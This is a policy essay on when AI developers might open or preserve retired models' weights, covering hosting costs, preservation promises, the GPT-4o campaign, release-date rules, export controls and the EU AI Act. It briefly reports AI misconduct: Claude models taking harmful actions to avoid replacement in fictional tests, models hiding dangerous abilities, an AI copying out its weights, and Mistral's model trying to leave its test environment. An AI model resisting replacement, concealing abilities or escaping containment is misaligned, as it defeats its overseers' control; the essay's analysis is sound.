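| Full open weights | Almost none | The same, and build products on it | No |

A research licence gives researchers almost as much as open weights do. Criminals ignore licence terms, so the licence mainly protects the developer's business and should not count as a safety measure.

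### Why hosting an old model is expensive

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Hosting ten old models therefore costs about ten times as much as hosting one, even if few people use them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, splits the cost of keeping old models available into two parts. Engineers have to keep each model working with the company's changing systems, and the company has to either keep a copy loaded or load one whenever a request arrives, which is slow and expensive. Mowshowitz supports keeping access to major releases but admits he doesn't know the cost even to the nearest order of magnitude.

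If an old model needs eight processors just to be ready for use, and requests keep them busy 2 per cent of the time, the developer pays for 50 times as much computing as its customers use. Ten such models tie up 80 processors but have only enough work to keep eight busy 20 per cent of the time. The developer could load the models in turn on one set of eight and use 90 per cent fewer processors.

Users would have to wait for their model's turn. Someone repeating an experiment can usually wait, but a company whose product depends on the model cannot. Mowshowitz suggests a compromise of this kind, with higher prices and worse performance if necessary.

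Without such an arrangement, developers tend to close old models in batches. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 among those due to close that day, along with any fine-tuned models built on the seventeen. The list also includes the first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024. Later versions of GPT-4o were to stay in the API for a while, but a researcher who used the first cannot assume they behave the same way.

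### Access for people who ask

The model behind ChatGPT's 2022 launch is no longer available to the public. *AI Model History is Being Lost* points out that outsiders cannot run new tests on it or compare it with current models. They also lose a way to hold the company to account, because they cannot check claims about a withdrawn model's biases.

The essay discusses several remedies that Johnson and Obradovich proposed in 2024. A developer could load an old model on request and charge users for computing and monitoring, which would discourage requests made without a good reason. A public body or another company could host old models from many developers and share the costs among them. Lawmakers could also make sure developers face no penalty for keeping outdated models available.

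*AI Model History is Being Lost* expresses doubt that any of this will happen, because companies have little to gain and demand may be too small to pay for a separate host. It also warns that a company could refuse access to a journalist who was investigating it. Low demand is less of a problem for a developer that already owns the computers. Refusals are harder to address while the developer decides who may examine its own model, but a neutral board, like the one the Stanford report proposed for staged releases, could decide instead.

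In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of its Codex models, which wrote computer code, three days' notice that it would withdraw them. Researchers objected that nobody would be able to reproduce the results of the many published experiments that had used Codex. OpenAI then kept the models available through its programme for researchers, which dealt with the immediate problem but left OpenAI to decide who qualified. A developer could avoid such a dispute by announcing a research arrangement together with the retirement date.

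### Anthropic's promise and Claude Opus 3

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it uses significantly inside the company from then on. Anthropic listed four drawbacks of retiring models:

- In fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse.
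- Some users value a particular model even when its successors are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

Anthropic does not argue that its old models have become safer to share, and its promise to store them does not loosen access. A stored model is as unavailable to the public as a deleted one until somebody loads it again. Storage only preserves Anthropic's option to host the model or publish its weights later.

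Keeping that choice open is cheap. *Model weight preservation*, an essay about the promise, gives estimates of less than $100 a year for storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimates are plausible but weak evidence, since they came from three chatbots. Even Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Guarding the weights well would cost more than storing them.

The promise lasts only as long as the company, and Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes and hold them until they are safe to release. This would be an improvement, since a bankrupt company's creditors might otherwise decide what happens to the weights.

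People also disagree about the reasons for preserving weights. Simon Willison, quoted in Mowshowitz's post, fully supports archiving them but dismisses the idea that a model has a morally relevant wish to stay in service. *Model weight preservation* takes AI welfare seriously but doubts that storage helps much. It compares the weights to a person's DNA: if someone kept your DNA after your death and used it to create new people, you would not have survived, and a single stored copy of the weights may do just as little for any being associated with the model. An AI system that reasoned this way would not be reassured by a promise to preserve its weights, which weakens the safety reason as well. The essay supports the promise mainly because it sets a good precedent.

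The benefits to users and researchers are much less controversial, but they depend on somebody being able to use the model. Anthropic went further toward keeping a retired model usable with Claude Opus 3, which it released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying subscribers to its chat service can still use the model. API customers have to apply, and the company says it intends to approve applications liberally.

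Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting. It described Opus 3 as its most aligned model at the time of release, meaning the one that best followed the values it was trained towards. It did not compare the model's dangers with those of open-weight alternatives, but it had little need to for hosted access, because it could withdraw the model.

Opus 3 is also an odd example of loosening. It is more accessible than retired models normally are, but API customers now need permission to use it, which they didn't before. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, and is unlikely to do so for every retired model because each one costs money to serve.

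Anthropic also interviews models about their retirement. Opus 3's answers included a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so the company gave it a newsletter and planned to post its essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them. Anthropic accepts that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers, which makes the answers a poor guide to how much access people should have to the model.

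### When a developer might need to delete the weights

Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts much of the case for keeping old models but argues that Anthropic should not have made its promise. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, partly because a capable model might hide them.
2. A developer may therefore discover, after release, that a model is extremely dangerous, for example because it can help build biological weapons.
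3. If the developer keeps the weights, an outsider could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out.
4. If the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights is reckless, so the developer should delete them.
5. This situation is plausible enough that the developer should not promise in advance to keep every model.

He also rejects storing weights so that models will not misbehave to avoid shutdown. He thinks that if people have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI system, they should not have built and released that system.

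*Model weight preservation* treats the worry about dangerous abilities as fairly compelling. One reply it considers is that an unconditional promise would help people make deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. But it expresses doubt that anyone would believe such a promise, and suggests that one with exceptions for safety would be more credible. This seems right, provided the developer states the exceptions in advance, because a general exception for "safety" would let a company delete an embarrassing model whenever it liked.

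A commenter on Häggström's post proposed keeping the dangerous model on computers with no connection to the outside world. Safety researchers could study it there, and the developer could set a date for deleting it. This keeps most of the research value and removes the easiest routes for theft, though an insider could still copy the model.

A deletion date, or at least a review date, also makes sense because the small yearly risk of theft adds up. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, it reaches about 2 per cent over 20 years. Most of a stolen model's abilities would be obsolete by then, but its ability to help someone make a biological weapon with no good defence might not be.

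Häggström's argument is weaker for an overtaken model than for a new one. If the successor has the same dangerous ability, deleting the old model achieves little while the successor's weights are stored on many more servers. The argument is stronger when the old model has a dangerous skill that its successors lack, perhaps because the developer filtered their training data. The developer should then delete or isolate the old model, because it may be the only one with that skill.

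### The campaign to open GPT-4o

Anthropic acted on Claude Opus 3 before there was any large campaign for it. OpenAI has faced more than a year of campaigning over GPT-4o, and campaigners have changed their requests as access has shrunk.

During the protests of August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held an online question session, which users filled with complaints. When he agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying subscribers, he said the company would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to offer it. OpenAI later justified removing the model in February 2026 by noting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

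Campaigners dispute what that figure means. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from February 2026, objects that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. Low use is poor evidence of low demand if the company makes a model hard to select. A small share can also be a lot of people. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek report of the withdrawal, puts the number of users at about 800,000. That estimate applies a daily share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, so the number on any one day was probably lower.

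*Save GPT-4o* asked OpenAI to publish the weights under a non-commercial research licence. By 11 October 2026 it had 472 signatures, according to 量子位, while a petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API had 23,930. The larger petition had been open since April 2025, which explains some of the difference. But most supporters probably wanted to talk to the model, and they could not do that with the weights unless somebody hosted the model for them on a rack of processors.

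Other campaigners have asked for something in between. In February 2026, the #keep4o community demanded renewed access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the release of its text-only weights. Leaving out sound and images might prevent some misuse, such as imitating a voice, though it is unclear how cleanly OpenAI could separate them from text. Another petition, *save gpt 4o because personality matters*, suggests a frozen version for paying subscribers, or a smaller downloadable model trained to imitate GPT-4o. The smaller model would be easier to run at home, but researchers could not use it to repeat old experiments because it would be a different model.

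The claim that an equal open-weight model removes most of the benefit of opening an old one is weaker for these users, because a rival with the same test scores does not replace a manner of speaking they miss. In campaigners' figures from *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, 36 per cent of posts gave a trusted relationship as a reason to keep GPT-4o, and 18 per cent said that replacements had not worked. The posts came from people who cared enough to write, so they do not represent all ChatGPT users.

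Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) takes the opposite view. The group, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that GPT-4o harmed scores of people and that the company knew of the danger from the start. The warmth that campaigners want to preserve may be closely related to the behaviour described in the lawsuits, which makes a compromise difficult. OpenAI could host GPT-4o and send sensitive conversations to a safer model, but campaigners petitioned against such rerouting in September 2025.

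In late July 2026, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. According to 量子位, the coalition based its case on the low risk ratings in the August 2024 system card, OpenAI's account of its safety tests.

The card is weak support for publishing these weights. According to ConductAtlas, it also rated the model medium risk for persuasion, the category closest to the harms alleged in court. OpenAI used the ratings to decide whether it could deploy a model on its own servers, not whether it could publish the weights. The coalition wants a version that came out seven months after the card, so the published scores may not describe it accurately.

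The coalition could make a better argument from marginal risk. Phi-4 was close to GPT-4o on general tests in 2024, and open-weight models have improved a lot since. They have probably matched GPT-4o's dangerous technical skills, though someone would have to test this. The comparison would not address the risk to vulnerable users or the possibility that the weights contain private data.

Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, cites xAI's publication of older Grok models as a precedent and says that only a wish for control stops OpenAI from doing the same. But Mowshowitz argues that publishing Anthropic's retired models would expose trade secrets, and OpenAI may have the same concern.

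In the latest proposal, dated 7 October 2026, a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba asks OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data, internal tools or training methods. OpenAI would not have to pay to host the model. BlueBeba complains that the company considers GPT-4o obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away forever. Both can be true because a model that few customers choose may still reveal how its developer builds current ones.

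As of 11 October, OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests, according to 量子位. The July coalition had asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights if it was still undecided about publishing them. An independent developer asked for even less in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum: that the company disclose whether it keeps or deletes the weights of models like GPT-4o. OpenAI could answer without giving anyone access. A promise to keep GPT-4o's weights, with stated exceptions for safety, would require little more of OpenAI and would leave time to arrange hosted access for researchers.

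## Releasing on a fixed date or when a successor arrives

OpenAI has not said whether it will ever publish GPT-4o's weights, so campaigners for the model have no date to wait for. A developer could avoid this uncertainty by announcing a rule when it launches a model. Under a fixed-date rule, it publishes the weights after a set time, such as 12 months. Under a successor rule, it publishes them once its next model is out and working reliably.

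Both rules are easy to apply because nobody has to run any tests. They also help people plan. If a developer announces that it will release a model's weights in March, a university can schedule a study around the release, and software companies can use the hosted model to find flaws in their own code before attackers can run their own copy unsupervised. A fixed date is especially hard to dispute because anyone can check whether the developer met it.

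Neither rule measures danger. A year after a model's launch, open-weight models may match it in everything or still be well behind in biology. If the model memorised someone's medical record, that record is still private on the release date. When a successor arrives, the developer has surpassed its own model, but outsiders may still be unable to download anything as capable as the older one.

A successor rule also makes the wait depend on how often the developer launches models and what it calls them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 five months later. The successor to Grok 4 could be Grok 4.1, which came out after four months, or Grok 4.5, which came out after a year. A developer that wanted to postpone publication could count only the later model as the successor.

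### xAI's record

xAI has promised releases under both rules and has a mixed record of keeping its word.

| Model | Launched | What xAI or Musk promised | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Release within the week (March 2024) | March 2024 |
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | Release once Grok 3 was stable (February 2025) | August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Release in about six months (August 2025) | No sign of them by early November 2026 |

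Musk announced on 11 March 2024 that xAI would open Grok-1, less than two weeks after he sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its founding mission. xAI published the weights six days later under Apache 2.0. They were for the raw model, which had not been trained for conversation. xAI announced Grok-1.5 eleven days after publishing Grok-1, so the release doesn't fit the pattern TechBriefly describes, in which xAI opens a model after newer versions stabilise.

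In February 2025, xAI said it would open Grok 2 as soon as Grok 3 was stable, which it expected within a few months, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*, a Dutch report on the launch of Grok 3. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 six months later. By then Grok 4 was out, so Grok 2.5 was two generations old. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI was late, because they had no agreed way to determine when Grok 3 had become stable.

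xAI also wrote its own licence for Grok 2.5. It allows research and, on certain conditions, commercial use, but forbids people from using the model or its output to train other general-purpose AI models. Apache 2.0 had put no such limit on Grok-1. A promise to "open" a model is therefore incomplete unless the developer also names the licence.

When xAI published Grok 2.5, Musk said that the company would open Grok 3 in about six months. People had been using Grok 3 since February, although the headline of Alomar's *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* makes this sound like a product launch.

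His estimate implied a release in late February 2026. Earlier that month, someone on X asked whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and Musk answered "Yes". He had only repeated his pledge, though TechBriefly wrote that this fulfilled it. According to reports in July, xAI had still not published the weights. By early November, the release was more than eight months late.

In the meantime, xAI published the source code of its programming assistant, Grok Build, on 15 July, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026). Researchers had found that earlier versions copied users' entire code repositories to the cloud without their explicit consent. The code lets people check what the assistant does with their files, but it does not include the weights of Grok 4.5, the model behind it.

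It is unclear why Grok 3 is late. Musk had announced SpaceX's acquisition of xAI less than a week before he confirmed the plan, and SpaceX may have had other priorities. xAI may also still use parts of Grok 3's design. People who had planned around February 2026 could do little about the delay.

### Promises that developers kept

Google DeepMind met a similar deadline with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. It announced the model in the journal Nature in May 2024 but did not release the code. Scientists could use a free server for non-commercial work, but it limited the number of predictions per day and the choice of molecules. Hundreds protested to Nature that they could not properly check or build on the results. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

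DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024, just in time to meet the deadline it had set in May, and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them. It had specified who would get access as well as when, and it had made the promise to scientists who were certain to notice if it was broken. The start-up Chai Discovery had already published the weights of a similar model, Chai-1, and a few days later a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another, Boltz-1, under a licence that allowed commercial use. DeepMind had set its deadline before it could know how quickly others would catch up.

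The French company Mistral set a shorter deadline for releasing Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion weights. It offered a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals* gave the date as 27 October. The weights appeared on 29 October, two days after the date CNA gave but within Mistral's own deadline.

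During those 23 days, Mistral let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. This was a good use of the delay, but the company had already announced the deadline, so a worrying result would have forced it to break a public promise. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, said that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it. The company cannot prevent this when other people run the model on their own computers.

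The model also changed while the testers were working. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), further training between the preview and the release raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, from 28 to 41 per cent. Unless Mistral also gave its partners the later version, some of their results come from a version noticeably worse at programming than the one people can now download. A developer that sets a fixed release date should also stop changing the model early enough for someone to test the final version.

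On Mistral's figures, the release probably added little to what open-weight models could already do in the areas it reported. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 40 per cent on the programming test, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro equalled Mistral's 79 per cent on a test of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws. The best closed models are well ahead in programming, with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scoring 60.9 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). If Mistral had trained a model as strong as Mythos 5.1, it would have released a model much further ahead of other open models on the same date.

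Mistral admits that the model could make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It also reports that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks. That figure applies to the published version, which an attacker can retrain to refuse fewer requests.

Moonshot set an even shorter deadline for Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company unveiled the model on 17 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve some of the customers it turned away.

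Moonshot released Kimi K3 for download even though White House officials had accused it of training the model on the output of Anthropic's Fable model and of using restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Moonshot had not publicly answered the accusations.

Commercial interest probably helps explain why Mistral and Moonshot kept their promises and xAI did not. Mistral markets itself to banks and manufacturers as a supplier that cannot cut them off. Stock told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". Failing to publish the weights would have undermined that claim, but xAI could sell its newer models without releasing Grok 3's weights. Outsiders should therefore have less confidence in a pledge about an old model than in one about a new product, since the developer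 may have little left to gain by keeping its promise.

### Choosing the length of the delay

The length of a safe delay depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose a closed model leads in every field at launch, its developer publishes the weights after D months, and other open-weight models match it after L months. If D is greater than L, an equally capable open-weight model has already been available for D − L months when the weights are published. If D is less than L, the release makes the model's abilities public L − D months earlier than they would otherwise have been.

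Mozilla puts the doubling time for the length of task that closed models can complete at 5.5 months, which gives a rough idea of the difference in ability. If open-weight models follow the same path L months later, and a developer publishes its old model D months after first releasing it, the old model can then complete tasks 2^((L − D)/5.5) times as long as the best open model can.

| Delay | If open models trail by 4 months | If open models trail by 18 months |
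|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months behind the best open model; tasks 0.78 times as long | 12 months ahead; tasks 4.5 times as long |
| 12 months | 8 months behind; 0.36 times as long | 6 months ahead; 2.1 times as long |
| 24 months | 20 months behind; 0.08 times as long | 6 months behind; 0.47 times as long |

If the lag is four months, all three delays seem long enough on this measure. But the six-month delay leaves little margin, since some estimates of the lag in cybersecurity reach seven months and nobody has a current estimate for biology. If the lag is 18 months, only the 24-month delay is long enough, and the six-month rule would give the public a model far beyond any other it could download.

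Open models could fall 18 months behind closed ones if the leading open developers stopped publishing, whether because of sanctions, new laws or their own choice. If closed models kept improving, the lag would grow by a month every month, from four months to 18 in just over a year. After eight months, a closed developer that releases its models once they are 12 months old would start publishing models ahead of all other open ones.

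From then on, the developer's own releases would be the best open-weight models. They would keep the lag at about 12 months, so it would never reach 18. Each release might add only a little to the last, but the developer itself would be raising the baseline. It could not justify its releases by saying that misusers already had an equally capable model from someone else.

Choosing 24 months to be safe also has drawbacks. With a four-month lag, the published model could handle tasks only about a twelfth as long as those the best open-weight model could handle, so few companies would want it. Defenders also need current models. Nolan reports that when Hugging Face responded to a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, Anthropic's models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from Z.AI. A two-year-old model would probably have been a poor replacement.

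A long delay could also leave researchers without access to a model for a while. The median closed model, as noted earlier, is retired about 16 months after release, so a 24-month rule would leave a gap of about eight months in which the developer no longer offered the model and had not yet published its weights. Hosting the model for approved researchers would fill the gap. A 12-month rule would usually avoid the gap, but would be less safe if the lag grew.

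### Rules that bind in advance

Musk could miss his own date because nothing bound him to it. Some software companies commit more firmly by writing the date into a licence. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced, a company publishes its source code immediately but limits commercial use. Each version then switches automatically to an open-source licence on a set date, at most four years after its publication.

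The Functional Source License, from the software company Sentry, shortens the wait to two years. Until then, people can use the code for almost anything except a competing product. Afterwards they can use it under Apache 2.0 or the MIT licence. Under either scheme, the company can change the terms for future versions but cannot cancel the promise for versions it has already published.

A software licence that becomes permissive on a fixed date works because users already have the code. Users of a closed model don't have its weights, so such a licence would give them nothing. The developer could instead leave a copy of the weights with an independent custodian, under a contract requiring publication on a certain date. Software suppliers already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, so that customers can get the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt.

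Escrow for AI models would need a way to stop a release in an emergency. Otherwise the custodian might have to publish a model even after someone discovered it could help make a biological weapon. The developer should not have sole control over stopping a release, since it could then use safety as an excuse to protect its business. Escrow also creates a second copy of the weights that thieves could target.

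Delayed licences are much better suited to models whose weights are already public under restrictive terms. Companies can fine-tune Mistral Large 4 and use it commercially, but news.at reports that they need a separate licence to offer it to others as a service. Mistral could have set a date for that restriction to end, and xAI could have done the same for its ban on training other models with Grok 2.5. Criminals can already ignore these terms, so lifting them adds little danger and a fixed date is enough without a safety test.

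The United States applies a fixed date to much more sensitive material. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, classified records of permanent historical value generally lose their classification at the end of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. An agency that wants to keep a record secret longer has to claim one of a fixed list of exemptions, and a panel of officials from several agencies can reject the claim.

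The list includes information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Secret information about nuclear weapon design is outside the scheme because a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, governs it. So even after 25 years, the government does not release its most dangerous secrets because of their age alone.

Automatic declassification has also been slow. President Clinton ordered it in 1995 and gave agencies five years to prepare, but he and his successor extended the deadline until the end of 2006. Archivists must also process declassified records before the public can see them, and in 2009 the National Archives had a backlog of about 400 million pages.

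AI developers could copy this scheme's burden of proof. A developer would publish a model's weights 12 months after launch unless it persuaded an outside panel that the model fell under a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons. But the panel would need evidence about what the model can do, so the developer would lose the main advantage of a fixed date, which is that nobody has to run tests.

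## Releasing when evidence or defences meet a stated condition

If someone has to collect evidence about a model anyway, a developer could use that evidence, rather than a fixed date, to decide when to loosen access. It would announce a condition at launch, such as the existence of an equally capable open-weight model, and loosen access once someone showed that the condition held. Governments and developers have already written several such conditions. Most concern exports or safety duties, not the publication of old weights, but they show how such conditions work and how they go wrong.

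### A comparable model exists

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, made the most direct attempt to tie a restriction to open-weight models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for companies from a short list of trusted countries. The rule covered any closed model "trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'", where an operation is one step of arithmetic.

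A note to the rule then exempted closed models that open ones had overtaken. A model escaped control if its developer had used "fewer 'operations' than the number needed" to train a model "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", as the most advanced published one. To apply this, an exporter would:

1. Find the open-weight model with the best overall benchmark results.
2. Estimate N, the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model using "the most efficient 'published' methods".
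3. Compare N with C, the number of operations used to train the closed model. The exporter needs a licence only if C is at least 10²⁶ and at least N.

Suppose the threshold N is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is exempt, and one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ is not. If a better open-weight model then raises N to 5 × 10²⁶, the second model becomes exempt too, even though it hasn't changed.

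The Bureau reasoned that anyone who could download the best open-weight model would have "no incentive to divert" a weaker closed one. It also expected controls on models behind the frontier to be ineffective because foreign suppliers would keep offering such models.

This condition is weak because it compares models by the computing used to train them rather than by their ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself observed that closed developers had secret methods for getting more ability from the same amount of computing. A developer with such methods could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model better than any open one and still qualify for the exemption. The reverse error is worse for ageing models. Suppose a developer wastefully used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that an open-weight model has since beaten. If the exemption's limit is 3 × 10²⁶, the old model still needs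 a licence.

To give companies certainty, the Bureau added that N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". But as training methods improved, closed developers could have trained stronger models without exceeding N.

The Bureau anticipated one way developers could game the count. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished text generated by a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that text and to train the closed model. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on the output of a closed model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, would therefore count as at least 1.3 × 10²⁶ and exceed the basic limit.

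The rule did not restrict publication, so a company could put its weights online without a licence but might need one to store the same file on a server abroad. The Bureau judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being, and knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The exemption would therefore have relaxed only the control of closed weights, once open models overtook them.

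Applying the exemption would also have been difficult. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary of the rule, warned that classifying one's own model against an open one might cause headaches or nightmares. An exporter could instead ask the Bureau to classify the model, or rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. This feature is worth copying because it lets someone other than the developer compare the models.

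On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status. It told its officials not to enforce the rule, and promised a formal notice and a replacement later. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the text of the regulations remained unchanged until the notice appeared. Because the rule ended before anyone had to use its exemption for overtaken models, the announcement is not evidence that the exemption was a bad idea.

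US export law has an older, similar procedure for ordinary goods. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a company can argue that an export control is pointless because foreign suppliers already sell an equivalent product. The company must meet four criteria, which would apply to model weights with some changes.

| Legal criterion | What it means for goods | What it could mean for model weights |
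|---|---|---|
| "Available-in-fact" | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | The relevant misusers can download and run the other model |
| "Non-U.S. source" | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Unsuitable, because it would exclude gpt-oss, which anyone can download |
| "Sufficient quantity" | There is enough of the item to make the control ineffective | Copies are unlimited, but the processors to run them are not |
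| "Comparable quality" | The item is alike in function, performance and other key characteristics | The other model is as good at the dangerous use |

The definition of comparable quality includes "any other attribute relevant to the purpose for which the control was placed". This is a better test for AI models than the 2025 rule's benchmark average. If a developer restricted a model because of its biology skills, a rival's success at programming would not count towards comparable quality.

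Once the Bureau accepts that a claim has enough evidence, it opens an assessment, announces it publicly and consults the Departments of Defense and State. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary lifts the control unless the President overrides the decision on national security grounds. After an override, the President must negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to end the supply. Such negotiations make some sense for machine tools, but they can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

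Claimants can submit manufacturers' catalogues and brochures as evidence. The nearest equivalent for AI is a developer's own benchmark scores, which can overstate a model's abilities, as DeepSeek's did for V4 Pro. Anyone adapting the procedure should require independent tests.

A procedure like this can also fall into neglect. In May 2026 its list of "controlled countries" still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. The procedure would not have helped AI companies in 2025 either, because it applies only to items controlled for national security, and the Bureau had listed model weights under regional stability and anti-terrorism.

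### The model stays under a danger ceiling

A developer can instead promise to loosen access only if the model is below a fixed level of danger. Large developers already define such levels as capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones.

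A threshold like this does not change when a newer model appears, so a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon at launch can still do so ten years later. A model's rating might still fall if the developer had set it as a precaution. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it had not shown this. Better tests could later justify lighter safeguards or show that the caution was warranted.

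Developers should not use a risk rating for hosted use to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model reaches a given level of risk at a lower level of ability, because more people can alter it and nobody can monitor them. Suppose a developer treats a score of 60 on a biology test as dangerous for a hosted model and 45 as dangerous for published weights. The developer can return an old model that scores 50 to the API but should not publish its weights.

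Tse and colleagues' framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards. For a yellow-zone model, the options are staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting while the developer evaluates the weights. A red-zone model stays unreleased. An old model could move from yellow to green as society's defences improve. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are published, the only measures the framework can offer are ones for others to take, such as the sites that host copies.

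Some frameworks also let a developer relax its safeguards because of what a rival does. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

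Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a similar clause before the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic might lower its own protections if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic's model would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Meta's 2025 framework included the comparison in the threshold, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, a model could drop below the threshold when someone else released an equivalent.

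These clauses let a company drop a precaution that no longer protects anyone. But, like the rising baseline, they also let the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest. OpenAI's version is the best because it lists what the company must do before relying on a rival's release, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met those conditions.

The clauses are also much safer for hosted access, where the developer can restore a filter if the rival withdraws its system. They should not authorise publishing the weights without a separate test of them.

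### A regulator reviews the classification

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this category if its abilities "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also decide to place a model in this category.

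A provider whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can later ask for a reassessment. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The provider must wait six months after the designation before asking, and another six months after a refusal. For a closed model with the median life of 16.4 months, that allows at most two requests before the model retires.

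Several of the Commission's criteria, including the number of weights and the amount of training computation, cannot change as a model ages. Others can, such as benchmark results, which may look ordinary beside those of newer models, and the number of business users, which may fall. A fall in users is a reasonable argument for lighter duties on a hosted service, because a fault then affects fewer people. It is a weak argument for lighter duties on published weights, because one skilled attacker can do a lot of damage with a model that nearly everyone else has abandoned.

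The Act gives this right of reassessment to providers of models that the Commission designated. A provider whose model crosses the computing threshold must notify the Commission, and can argue at that point that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. So a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could fall far behind the most advanced models and still be over the threshold. The Commission can raise the threshold only by adopting a legal act.

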